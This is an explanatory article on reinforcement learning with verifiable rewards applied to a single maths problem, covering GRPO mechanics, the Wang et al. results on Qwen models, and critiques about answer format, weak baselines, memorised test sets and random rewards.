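# Reinforcement learning on a single training example: what one verified maths problem does for a language model's reasoning

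## How a model is trained on one maths problem, and what it gained

A large language model starts as a base model, a network that has learnt only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Base models can often solve a school maths problem, but not reliably. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to make them more reliable. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final result of each against a stored answer, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Nobody supplies worked solutions for the model to copy. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5, two Chinese reasoning models from early 2025, owe much of their skill to this kind of training.

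RLVR ordinarily uses thousands of problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (April 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft, the University of Washington and three other universities tested how few are needed. They reported that training a small model on a single problem raised its score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. The same model reached the same score when trained on 1,209 problems. The researchers call training on one problem 1-shot RLVR.

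### From sampled answers to a training signal

Each complete answer that the model writes during training is a rollout. Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for one problem and scores each against the rest of its group. The reward r is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it does not. The advantage of rollout i in a group of G is then

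A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

In a group of 8 rollouts with 4 correct, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 while wrong ones get −1. If only one rollout is correct, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. A rare success therefore has far more weight than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no signal.

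Training minimises a sum of three terms. The main term, the policy gradient loss, raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. It multiplies each advantage by the rollout's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that produced it. GRPO clips this ratio to a band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the model. The second term, the KL divergence loss, penalises drift from a reference model, normally the model as it was before training, and has a small coefficient of 0.001.

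The entropy loss is the third term. Entropy here means how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the response. The coefficient is −0.001, and because training minimises the total loss, the negative sign favours more varied answers. GRPO can run without this term, but verl, the software library that Wang and colleagues used, includes it by default, and it matters late in training.

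### One problem, 1,024 answers per step

The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. For comparison, Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with answers, and called this set DSR-sub. In the single-problem runs, they copied one problem 128 times to fill a batch. Wang, the first author, explains in the slides of a talk on the paper that they did this because verl, the training software, needs at least one example for each graphics processor.

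At each step, the model writes 8 rollouts for each of the 128 copies of the problem, 1,024 in all, each up to 3,072 tokens long. The software splits them into eight portions and updates the model once on each. Training runs for up to 2,000 steps, so the model may attempt the same problem about two million times. It learns from the rollouts, which vary even though the problem stays the same.

Wang and colleagues picked the problem using a measure they call the historical variance score. They first trained the model on all of DSR-sub for 500 steps and recorded the share of correct rollouts for each problem in every pass through the data. A problem's score is the variance of those shares. It is near zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and high if the success rate changes a lot during training. They based the score on earlier findings that varied rewards and medium difficulty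 help this kind of training. They named the problems by rank, from π1 with the highest variance to π1209 with the lowest.

### The wind on the sail

π1 is an algebra problem in the dress of physics. The pressure P of wind on a sail varies jointly with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What wind speed puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet? The first set of values gives k = 1/256. Putting k into the second gives V³ = 2048, and the cube root of 2048 is about 12.699.

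The stored answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong because of a rounding error. Before training, the base model completes the steps up to the cube root with high probability, but its final answers vary. Out of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% in 12.8. Since the checking program rewards only answers that match the stored one, nearly all of the correct answers get no reward. If the first training rollouts fall in the same proportions, about four groups in ten contain at least one 12.8, usually just one, which gets the large advantage of +2.65. Training therefore begins by pushing the model away from the correct value and towards the wrong one.

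The wrong label does no visible harm. When Wang and colleagues corrected it to 12.7 and trained again, the best MATH500 score was 73.4%, compared with 74.8% with the wrong label. The model's gain from π1 can therefore hardly come from learning the value of a cube root.

The other much-studied problem, π13, comes from geometry and has an exact answer. It gives three points on a circle and a line, mx + y − 1 = 0, that cuts the circle in a chord of length 4. It asks for m, which is 4/3. The base model found this answer in 21.9% of 128 attempts. The model could therefore sometimes solve each problem before training.

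### The scores

Besides MATH500, Wang and colleagues tested on five harder or broader sets. Two are the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American invitational competition, with 30 problems each. The others are 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, a competition one level below AIME; Minerva Math, with 272 undergraduate science and maths questions; and OlympiadBench, with 675 olympiad-level problems.

| Training set | Problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
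|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| π1 | 1 | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| π13 | 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| π1 and π13 | 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| DSR-sub | 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The headline figures of 73.6% and 35.7% thus come from training on π13, although the paper examines π1 in detail. Training on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes, raised the average to 36.7%, 0.1 percentage points more than training on the pair.

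The scores in the lower four rows are too close to support a ranking. A score near 74% on 500 questions has a sampling error of about two points, and the gap between π1 and DSR-sub on MATH500 is only four questions. Wang and colleagues also saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six tests themselves. This raises all the trained models' scores a little, though it should affect the comparison between training sets less than the absolute scores. The untrained model's score also changes from 36.0% to 39.6% when the software stores the model at a different numerical precision. These effects are far too small to explain a gain of 37 points, but in the NeurIPS version of the paper, Wang and colleagues count only 8.6 of those points as improvement beyond answer format.

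Wang and colleagues describe their result as an observation and write that training on one problem saves no computation and may need more. Each step uses 1,024 rollouts whether the batch holds one problem or 128 different ones. The run on π13 took 2,000 steps to reach its best average, compared with 1,560 for the run on DSR-sub. The researchers also had to train on the full set, with all its answers, to find π1 and π13 by their variance. The method reduces the number of distinct problems trained on, but Wang adds in the slides that the result does not make larger datasets useless.

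π1 matches DSR-sub less closely on other models. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's six-test average from 22.4% to 40.2%, compared with 42.8% for DSR-sub. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general-purpose model of the same family, went from 2.0% to 15.0% with π1 and 22.0% with DSR-sub. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learnt from long worked solutions, rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with π1 and 49.1% with DSR-sub. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved little with either, from 17.5% to 19.0% with π1 and 19.8% with DSR-sub. Across these four models, training on one problem produced roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the gain from the full set. The ranking used to choose π1 came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B alone, so part of the shortfall may be because π1 is not the best choice for the other models. Adding a few problems helps, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 42.5% with four.

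The result also holds when PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, replaces GRPO. With PPO, training on π1 brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 33.8%, and training on DSR-sub brought it to 35.4%.

### Which problems work

To test whether the effect was limited to π1 and π13, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of their ranking. The scores below come from the saved version of the model that did best on MATH500 alone, so those for π1 and π13 are slightly higher than the ones given earlier.

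| Problem | Subject | MATH500 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | Algebra | 74.0% | 38.0 |
| π2 | Number theory | 70.6% | 34.6 |
| π4 | Number theory | 65.6% | 29.6 |
| π7 | Intermediate algebra | 64.0% | 28.0 |
| π11 | Number theory | 64.0% | 28.0 |
| π13 | Geometry | 74.4% | 38.4 |
| π16 | Algebra | 67.0% | 31.0 |
| π17 | Counting and probability | 67.2% | 31.2 |
| π605 | Precalculus | 71.8% | 35.8 |
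| π606 | Number theory | 64.4% | 28.4 |
| π1201 | Geometry | 71.4% | 35.4 |
| π1207 | Geometry | 54.0% | 18.0 |
| π1208 | Counting and probability | 45.0% | 9.0 |
| π1209 | Precalculus | 72.2% | 36.2 |

Twelve of the 14 problems each add between 28 and 38 points. Within that range, the variance score is a poor predictor of how much a problem adds. π1209, ranked last, adds more than π2, and Wang and colleagues say their criterion is not necessarily the best one. It was somewhat useful on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones.

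The two exceptions, π1207 and π1208, arise because the model almost never produces the stored answer. π1207 is about a folded sheet of paper, and its stored answer is wrong (4/5 instead of 2/3). π1208 is a two-part probability question, with the answer 961/1280, that is too hard for the model. Nearly every group of eight responses therefore receives only zero rewards, so every advantage is zero. The scores still rise, partly because of the entropy loss, which doesn't depend on rewards.

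The problem's subject matters surprisingly little. Each of the 12 productive problems raised the score in all seven subject areas of MATH500, and training on a problem did not always help its own subject most. Training on π11, a number theory problem, brought the number theory score to 66.1%, while training on π605, a precalculus problem, brought it to 82.3%. The gains can also extend beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, training on π13 raised the base model's score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on DSR-sub instead lowered it to 42.2%.

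The amount of work in the problem does seem to matter. Wang and colleagues cut π1 down to the one step the model did unreliably, "calculate the cube root of 2048", and trained on that. The model then averaged 30.0% on the six tests, compared with 35.0% after training on the full problem. The 30.0% is little better than the 28.7% from a run that rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong. They explain that the full problem also requires setting up the formula and finding k, so the model's solutions can vary in more ways and training has more to select from. This is plausible, but it rests on a single pair of problems.

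### Choosing or designing the problem

Later work has looked for better ways to find a good problem than training on every candidate first. In *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proposed SHIFT, a selection method that needs neither training nor stored answers. The model attempts each problem once, and SHIFT measures how much its internal activations change between the start and end of the reasoning. A larger change is taken to predict a more useful problem. In a small check on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they trained the model separately on each of the five problems with the largest shift and each of the five with the smallest. The model gained 12.6 to 17.7 points from the large-shift problems and 2.3 to 12.0 from the small-shift ones, and the rank correlation between shift and gain was 0.82.

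Ten problems from the two extremes will show a stronger correlation than ten random ones would, so this is only a promising sign. SHIFT's main results are for small sets of problems, not single ones. Trained on seven problems selected from a pool of 350, the model scored 62.7% on 150 held-out MATH500 questions, compared with 53.7% when trained on seven random problems and 66.0% when trained on the whole pool.

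*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 30 single-problem runs, ten each on easy, medium and hard problems. A problem counted as hard if the base model failed all eight attempts at it. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved test accuracy. Some hard problems also improved it, but many lowered it sharply, in some cases below the untrained model's score.

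Hard problems can do harm because the model may solve them by guessing. In one of the harmful cases it printed "40" as the answer to a geometry question, with no reasoning, and was rewarded because 40 was right. Such lucky guesses are rare, and GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. π1207 and π1208 at least avoid this risk, since a problem that never earns a reward cannot reinforce a bad habit. π1 itself would count as hard more often than not, because 12.8 turns up in only about 6% of answers and eight attempts would usually miss it. Yet the model gets nearly all of π1 right, so a rewarded rollout usually contains sound reasoning up to the last digit. The success rate alone therefore does not distinguish a problem like π1 from one the model solves by guessing.

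The training problem can also be synthetic. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used strong models to generate about 500 questions mixing physics, chemistry and biology, and kept the one that required the widest range of mathematical skills, which they call a "polymath" sample. The problem is to find how many photons of a given wavelength are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The stored answer is 2, which the strong models consistently gave. With the constants in the question, two photons carry 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and the thirty bonds need 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the exact answer is 3. As with π1, training on this problem works even though the label is slightly off.

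Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.8% across eight subject areas, from mathematics to computer science, after training on the designed question, compared with 24.1% after π1 and 19.5% after 8,000 problems from MATH. On MATH500, it scored slightly higher after the 8,000 problems, 73.0% to 71.7% over three runs. The designed question's advantage does not carry over to every model. On OctoThinker-8B, a descendant of Llama, training on it left the MATH500 score at 14.0%, while training on the MATH problems raised the score to 73.0%.

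The size of the gain also depends heavily on how one measures the untrained model. Li and colleagues put its average at 6.4% in the eight-area comparison, which makes 30.8% look like a fivefold improvement. But they found that it already scores 30.3% on the full version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects and one of the sources for that comparison. Training on the designed question raised this score to 37.6%, while the score after training on π1 was 29.7%.

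## How much of the gain is better reasoning

A model's score on MATH500 can rise because it solves more problems or because it more often gives its answer in a form the scoring program can read. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lot of room to improve in the second way. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box (the LaTeX command \boxed{}), but before training only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained a box.

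### A reward for any readable answer

To measure the effect of format, Wang and colleagues trained the same model with a format reward, which is 1 for any response from which the checking program can read a final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, but training with it on DSR-sub still brought the model to 65.0% on MATH500.

| | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
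|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format reward, DSR-sub | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary RLVR, π13 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Gain from format | 29.0 points | 11.1 points |
| Remaining gain | 8.6 points | 7.0 points |

The last row shows the gain beyond format, as reported in Wang and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract. By this measure, format accounts for about three-quarters of the headline gain on MATH500 and three-fifths of the gain on the average. It accounts for a similar share of the MATH500 gain from ordinary RLVR on all of DSR-sub, which also ended at 73.6%. The format reward doesn't need many problems either, since with π1 alone it gave 65.4% on MATH500 and 29.2% on the average.

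The subtraction is slightly rough because some of the difference between the two models trained on DSR-sub is also due to format. The format-reward model boxed only 94% of its MATH500 answers, while the ordinary RLVR model boxed 100%. When the models were trained on π1, the two rewards led to similar shares of boxed answers, and ordinary RLVR still scored 7.4 points higher on MATH500 and 5.8 points higher on average. These differences are probably the better estimates of what π1 adds.

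The split also differs from test to test. With π1, the format reward alone produced 83% of the gain on OlympiadBench and about two-thirds of it on AMC and Minerva Math. On the 2024 AIME, it raised the score only from 6.7% to 8.8%, while ordinary RLVR reached 15.4%. That test has just 30 problems, but a smaller share makes sense there because a model gains little from finishing its answers to problems it cannot solve.

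Some training problems may only correct the format. Training on π4, π7, π11 or π606 brought the model to between 64.0% and 65.6% on MATH500, about the same as training with the format reward. With π11, the model reached its best score after only 20 steps. The evidence for better reasoning therefore comes from problems like π1 and π13, not from every problem that adds 28 points.

### Unfinished answers

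The word "format" suggests that the base model solved the problems but wrote the answers in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues checked this on several saved versions of the model from the run on π1. They asked QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not.

| Training step | Responses with a box | Correct (checking program) | Correct (QwQ-32B) |
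|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1300 | 96.6% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 1860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

QwQ-32B found no more correct answers in the base model's responses than the program did, so the program was not missing correct answers that the model had left unboxed. In many cases the model never reached an answer. Up to about 40% of its MATH500 responses ended by repeating the same words until the length limit, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Llama therefore has much less to gain from learning to stop repeating itself.

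In the first 60 steps, the share of boxed responses rose by 38 points and accuracy by 34. After that, the share of boxed responses fell slightly while accuracy rose by another 4.2 points, so format can hardly explain the later gain. If nearly all the correct answers were boxed, the model got about 60% of its boxed answers right before training, 72% at step 60 and 79% at step 1860. By then it was also finishing problems it used to abandon, which were probably harder than average. The model therefore seems to have improved at mathematics, though by much less than 37 points.

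Training on π1 helps the model stop repeating itself until it runs out of space, but a reward that ignores correctness helps almost as much. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the model learnt any mathematics from π1. It is still useful to users, and one could count it as better reasoning, because a model that runs out of space before finishing a solution has not solved the problem.

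### The same problem in the prompt

If training mostly brings out what the model can already do, a good prompt might bring out much of it too. Wang and colleagues tested in-context learning, which puts a worked example in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They placed π1 and the model's own solution to it before each test question.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
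|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No example | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| | π1 in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| | RLVR on π1 | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No example | 51.0% | 22.4% |
| | π1 in the prompt | 75.4% | 37.4% |
| | RLVR on π1 | 79.2% | 40.2% |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt improved scores by about 85% as much as training did. On Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the 2025 AIME, it did better than training. On the smaller model, the prompt's average gain was less than half that of training, so the case for training is much stronger there.

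The result depends heavily on the example. The four examples that Qwen's developers supply for this purpose brought the 7B model to only 59.2% on MATH500 and slightly lowered its average. Since π1 did much better than these, searching for good prompts might further narrow the gap to RLVR.

### The untrained model's true score

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that many papers on reinforcement learning had understated how well their models performed before training. They compared the starting scores reported in seven papers, including the one on training with a single example, against official figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low, and in several, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly evaluated. The likely causes of the low scores were answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature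 and limits on response length, all of which can be fixed without training.

Other groups have measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH500, while Wang and colleagues started from 51.0%. With the higher baseline, the gain from π1 would shrink from 28 points to about 15.

The prompt template is one source of such differences. A chat template wraps each question in fixed instructions and markers that a base model may never have seen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official template substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models. They argue that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from adapting to the template, which only restores the accuracy the model has without one.

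But comparing one group's baseline with another group's trained score proves little, because a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score and leave the difference unchanged. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without examples in its prompt to an untrained model with them, though they think training should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. The proper test is to run both models under the same improved settings, which is possible because Wang and colleagues have released their models.

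Their own analysis of format gives part of the answer, because it holds the evaluation fixed. It supports the critics on the size of the headline number, since most of the 37 points can be gained without any information about correct answers. But a low baseline does not easily explain the rest of the gain. With π1 in the prompt, the remaining advantage of training is 13.8 points on MATH500 for the 1.5B model and only 3.8 for the 7B model.

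Wang and colleagues picked the saved version of the model by its test scores, which favours versions that scored well by luck. A run of 2,000 steps produces 100 versions to choose from. The resulting bias matters little for a gain of 37 points but could matter for a remainder of six or seven. They chose the format-reward versions the same way, so some of the bias should cancel out.

RLVR in general can still produce a gain under a stricter procedure. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 problems and picked the version to test by its score on held-out training problems. They gave all models the same prompt, which asked for a boxed answer. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH500 and from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. However, forcing the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening,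 recovered 35% of the AIME improvement without any training.

### Memorised test problems

The base model may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, neither model completed any problem word for word, and Qwen answered only 2.0% correctly. The natural explanation is that MATH500 problems and their solutions were in Qwen's training data.

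If so, RLVR on π1 might raise the score by making the model better at recalling solutions. The test score would then be weak evidence of how well the model reasons on new problems.

The leak is uneven, however, which allows a partial check. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 42% of AMC problems and 20% of those from the 2024 AIME, but for none from the 2025 AIME and only one of the 272 in Minerva Math. On Minerva Math, training the 1.5B model on π1 gave 29.8% with ordinary RLVR and 22.1% with the format reward. The difference of 7.7 percentage points, or 21 questions, is about as large as the one on MATH500. So the gain beyond format also appears on a test that the 7B model had not memorised. The 1.5B model belongs to the same series and was probably trained on much the same text.

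### Rewards given at random

The suspicion of memorisation grew out of a stranger result. Shao and colleagues, with Wang among them, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, and described the outcome in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). These are the gains on MATH500, as Chandak and colleagues quote them:

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points |
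| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points |
| Correct answer to a single problem | 24.4 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Readable format | 16.4 points |

Training on one problem beat training with random rewards by only three points. So on this model and this test, a large gain after training on one problem is weak evidence that the model learned anything from it.

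Correct labels matter more on the 1.5B model. Wang and colleagues replaced the answers to 90% of DSR-sub with random wrong ones, which left about 120 correctly labelled problems. The six-test average fell from 35.9% to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on π1 alone.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of random rewards to memorisation. They tested this with a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so that no model can have seen them. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best it could do before training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from accurate rewards that it cannot learn from random ones. It bears on π1 only indirectly, because the experiment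 varied the reward and not the number of training problems.

Later studies found gains from random rewards in cases where memorisation is a less likely cause. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (December 2025) reported such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce. Their experiments still rely mainly on MATH500.

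Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided that test by using synthetic maths problems and OLMo-2, an open model with published versions from many points in its initial training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Versions from the final stage, which used selected high-quality and task-focused text, sometimes made large gains even with random rewards. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while no run without the instruction passed 23%.

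These figures come from the best runs, and the average gains were often much smaller. In another comparison, the best run of a late version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the mean gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. The results show that a model can improve without correct rewards on problems it has not memorised, provided it already has most of the ability. A leaked test is therefore one reason to distrust a gain on MATH500, but a gain on a test that had not leaked would not by itself prove that the model had learnt to reason.

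### Where one problem is enough

If 1-shot RLVR mainly brings out existing ability, it should work best on models that are already strong at the task. Wang and colleagues' results on other models fit this prediction fairly well. The table shows gains in the six-test average.

| Model | Gain from π1 | Gain from DSR-sub | Share from π1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.4 | 18.3 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 20.4 | 87% |
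| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.0 | 20.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 2.3 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.9 | 11.7 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 | 2.6 | 58% |

The two specialised maths base models come closest to the full-set result. The shares for Llama and the Instruct model mean little because they compare gains of only one to three points. The Instruct model is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after Alibaba tuned it to follow instructions. It scores 73.4% on MATH500 before any of this training, almost exactly the base model's score after training on π13. Training the Instruct model on π1 adds only 1.2 points, as one would expect if most of the base model's gain comes from learning to give a proper answer.

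Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested the idea outside mathematics. They measured how strong a model already was at a task with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, either on a full dataset or on one example chosen by the historical variance score. SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles, and Operation is part of the reasoning test KOR-Bench.

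| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

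Training on one example improved results where pass@k was already high, including on the Operation questions for both models. Neither model could complete any of those questions from a partial prompt, so memorisation does not explain that gain. Where pass@k was low, training on the full set still improved results considerably, but the single example had no effect.

The SynLogic failure is partly trivial, because the model never solved the chosen puzzle and so got no training signal from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, one that Qwen2.5-7B solved in five of 16 attempts and one that it solved in one of 16. The model soon mastered both and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. This result is stronger, because it shows that a single example can provide a training signal without producing general skill. However, the runs were short,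 and Wang and colleagues' best scores came after more than 1,500 steps.

In the same study, a format reward raised Qwen2.5-7B to 55.3% on MATH500, so by this second estimate format accounts for about 60% of the gain from the single example. The remaining 10 points are close to what Wang and colleagues found on their smaller model. Training on randomly drawn examples gave 58.7% and 63.0%, which are 3.4 and 7.7 points above the result with the format reward.

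### Gains on science questions

Transfer to other subjects would be better evidence of improved reasoning. Training on π13 raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, and on the harder ARC-Challenge from 30.2% to 33.4%. Training on π1 raised them to 52.0% and 32.2%. The ARC-Easy gain from π13 is well outside sampling error on about 2,400 questions, but Wang and colleagues' format-reward comparison covers only the mathematics tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better formatting.

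Much of the gain could come from answer format rather than better reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied four other pairs of 7B models, each a base model and its RLVR-trained successor. Lyu scored the same responses twice, first with answer-reading programs from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer whether or not it is in a box. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the more tolerant one, so 82% of the apparent gain was format. These figures cover only the comparisons in which a public program showed a clear gain and the tolerant one could read enough of both models' answers. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. Using language models to read a sample of the responses behind the 82% figure gave a share of 77%.

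On one ARC-Challenge question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ended with a boxed B. A program that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong because of where it put its answer. Mathematics was different, as Lyu found that both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer they gave.

The 82% figure does not carry over directly to π13, because it comes from larger models trained on many problems. On a pair of 32B models, the format share was only about 2%. The share also depends on the program that reads the answers. Wang and colleagues used Qwen's evaluation code, which accepts some unboxed letters, and Lyu put the format share at 56% for that code's answer-reading program. A program that expects answers outside a box can make the opposite error and mark a trained model down for using one. Until someone rescores the ARC responses, neither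 the rise after training on π13 nor the fall after training on DSR-sub is good evidence about reasoning in science.

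## Why test scores keep rising after the training problem is solved

When a model was trained on a single problem, either π1 or π13, its accuracy on that problem came close to 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. With π1, the average score on the six maths tests rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With π13, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

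For π1, this late rise makes up much of the gain that format cannot explain. The average rose from about 31.6% at step 100 to 35.0% at the end, while training on π1 with the format reward reached 29.2%. So 3.4 of the 5.8 points separating the two kinds of training came after the model had solved π1. The larger rise for π13 is harder to interpret. A rise of 9.9 points to 35.7% implies an average of only about 25.8% at step 500, which is less than the format reward achieves, so part of that rise may be the model learning to finish and box its answers. For both runs, the final average comes from the saved version with the best test average, which slightly inflates the late gains.

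When the model was trained on the many problems in DSR-sub instead, test scores stopped improving noticeably after about step 1,000, even though training accuracy had still not levelled off after 2,000 steps. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, saw a similar plateau when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the 7,500 MATH problems. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while MATH500 accuracy stayed near 72%. On Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt barely moved, but the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wang and colleagues measured only single-attempt accuracy, so they could have missed a similar drop during the late gains from π1.

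### Gibberish in training, normal answers in the test

At step 500, the model solved π1 with an ordinary derivation. By step 1,300, its solutions were longer and more varied in style. By step 1,860, it was mixing the correct calculation with unrelated words, fragments of code and characters from several languages. Wang and colleagues say this overfitting began at about step 1,400 for π1 and step 1,800 for π13. By then, the model had attempted the same problem well over a million times.

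At step 1,860, the model's answers to test problems were still readable, and its MATH500 accuracy was 74%. One MATH500 problem is to find the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. The untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. At step 1,860, the model wrote a normal solution and tried the rational root theorem, which it had not used at step 1,300. The words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" also became more common in its test answers, especially after about step 1,250, but slightly rarer in the run on DSR-sub. Using these words more often does not prove that the model reasoned better, but its test answers were clearly still changing long after it had solved π1.

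The gibberish probably survives because the reward doesn't discourage it. The checking program evaluates only the final answer, and the entropy loss favours unpredictable tokens. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a milder case, in which rollouts earned the reward although their reasoning contradicted itself. On problems where this was common, reasoning quality stayed low throughout training.

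### Learning from rare mistakes

GRPO can still learn from a solved problem if the model occasionally gets it wrong. A group of eight correct rollouts gives no signal, but with seven correct and one wrong, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

Wang and colleagues point out that training accuracy gets close to 100% but doesn't stay exactly there. At 99.9%, a step of 1,024 rollouts contains about one mistake, so about one group in 128 provides a signal. At 99%, about ten groups do. The entropy loss sustains these mistakes by making the model leave some probability on alternative tokens, a few of which lead to a wrong answer. A higher sampling temperature has a similar effect because it makes sampling favour the most likely tokens less. The default in these runs was 0.6, which favours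 those tokens more than the model's own probabilities do, while 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

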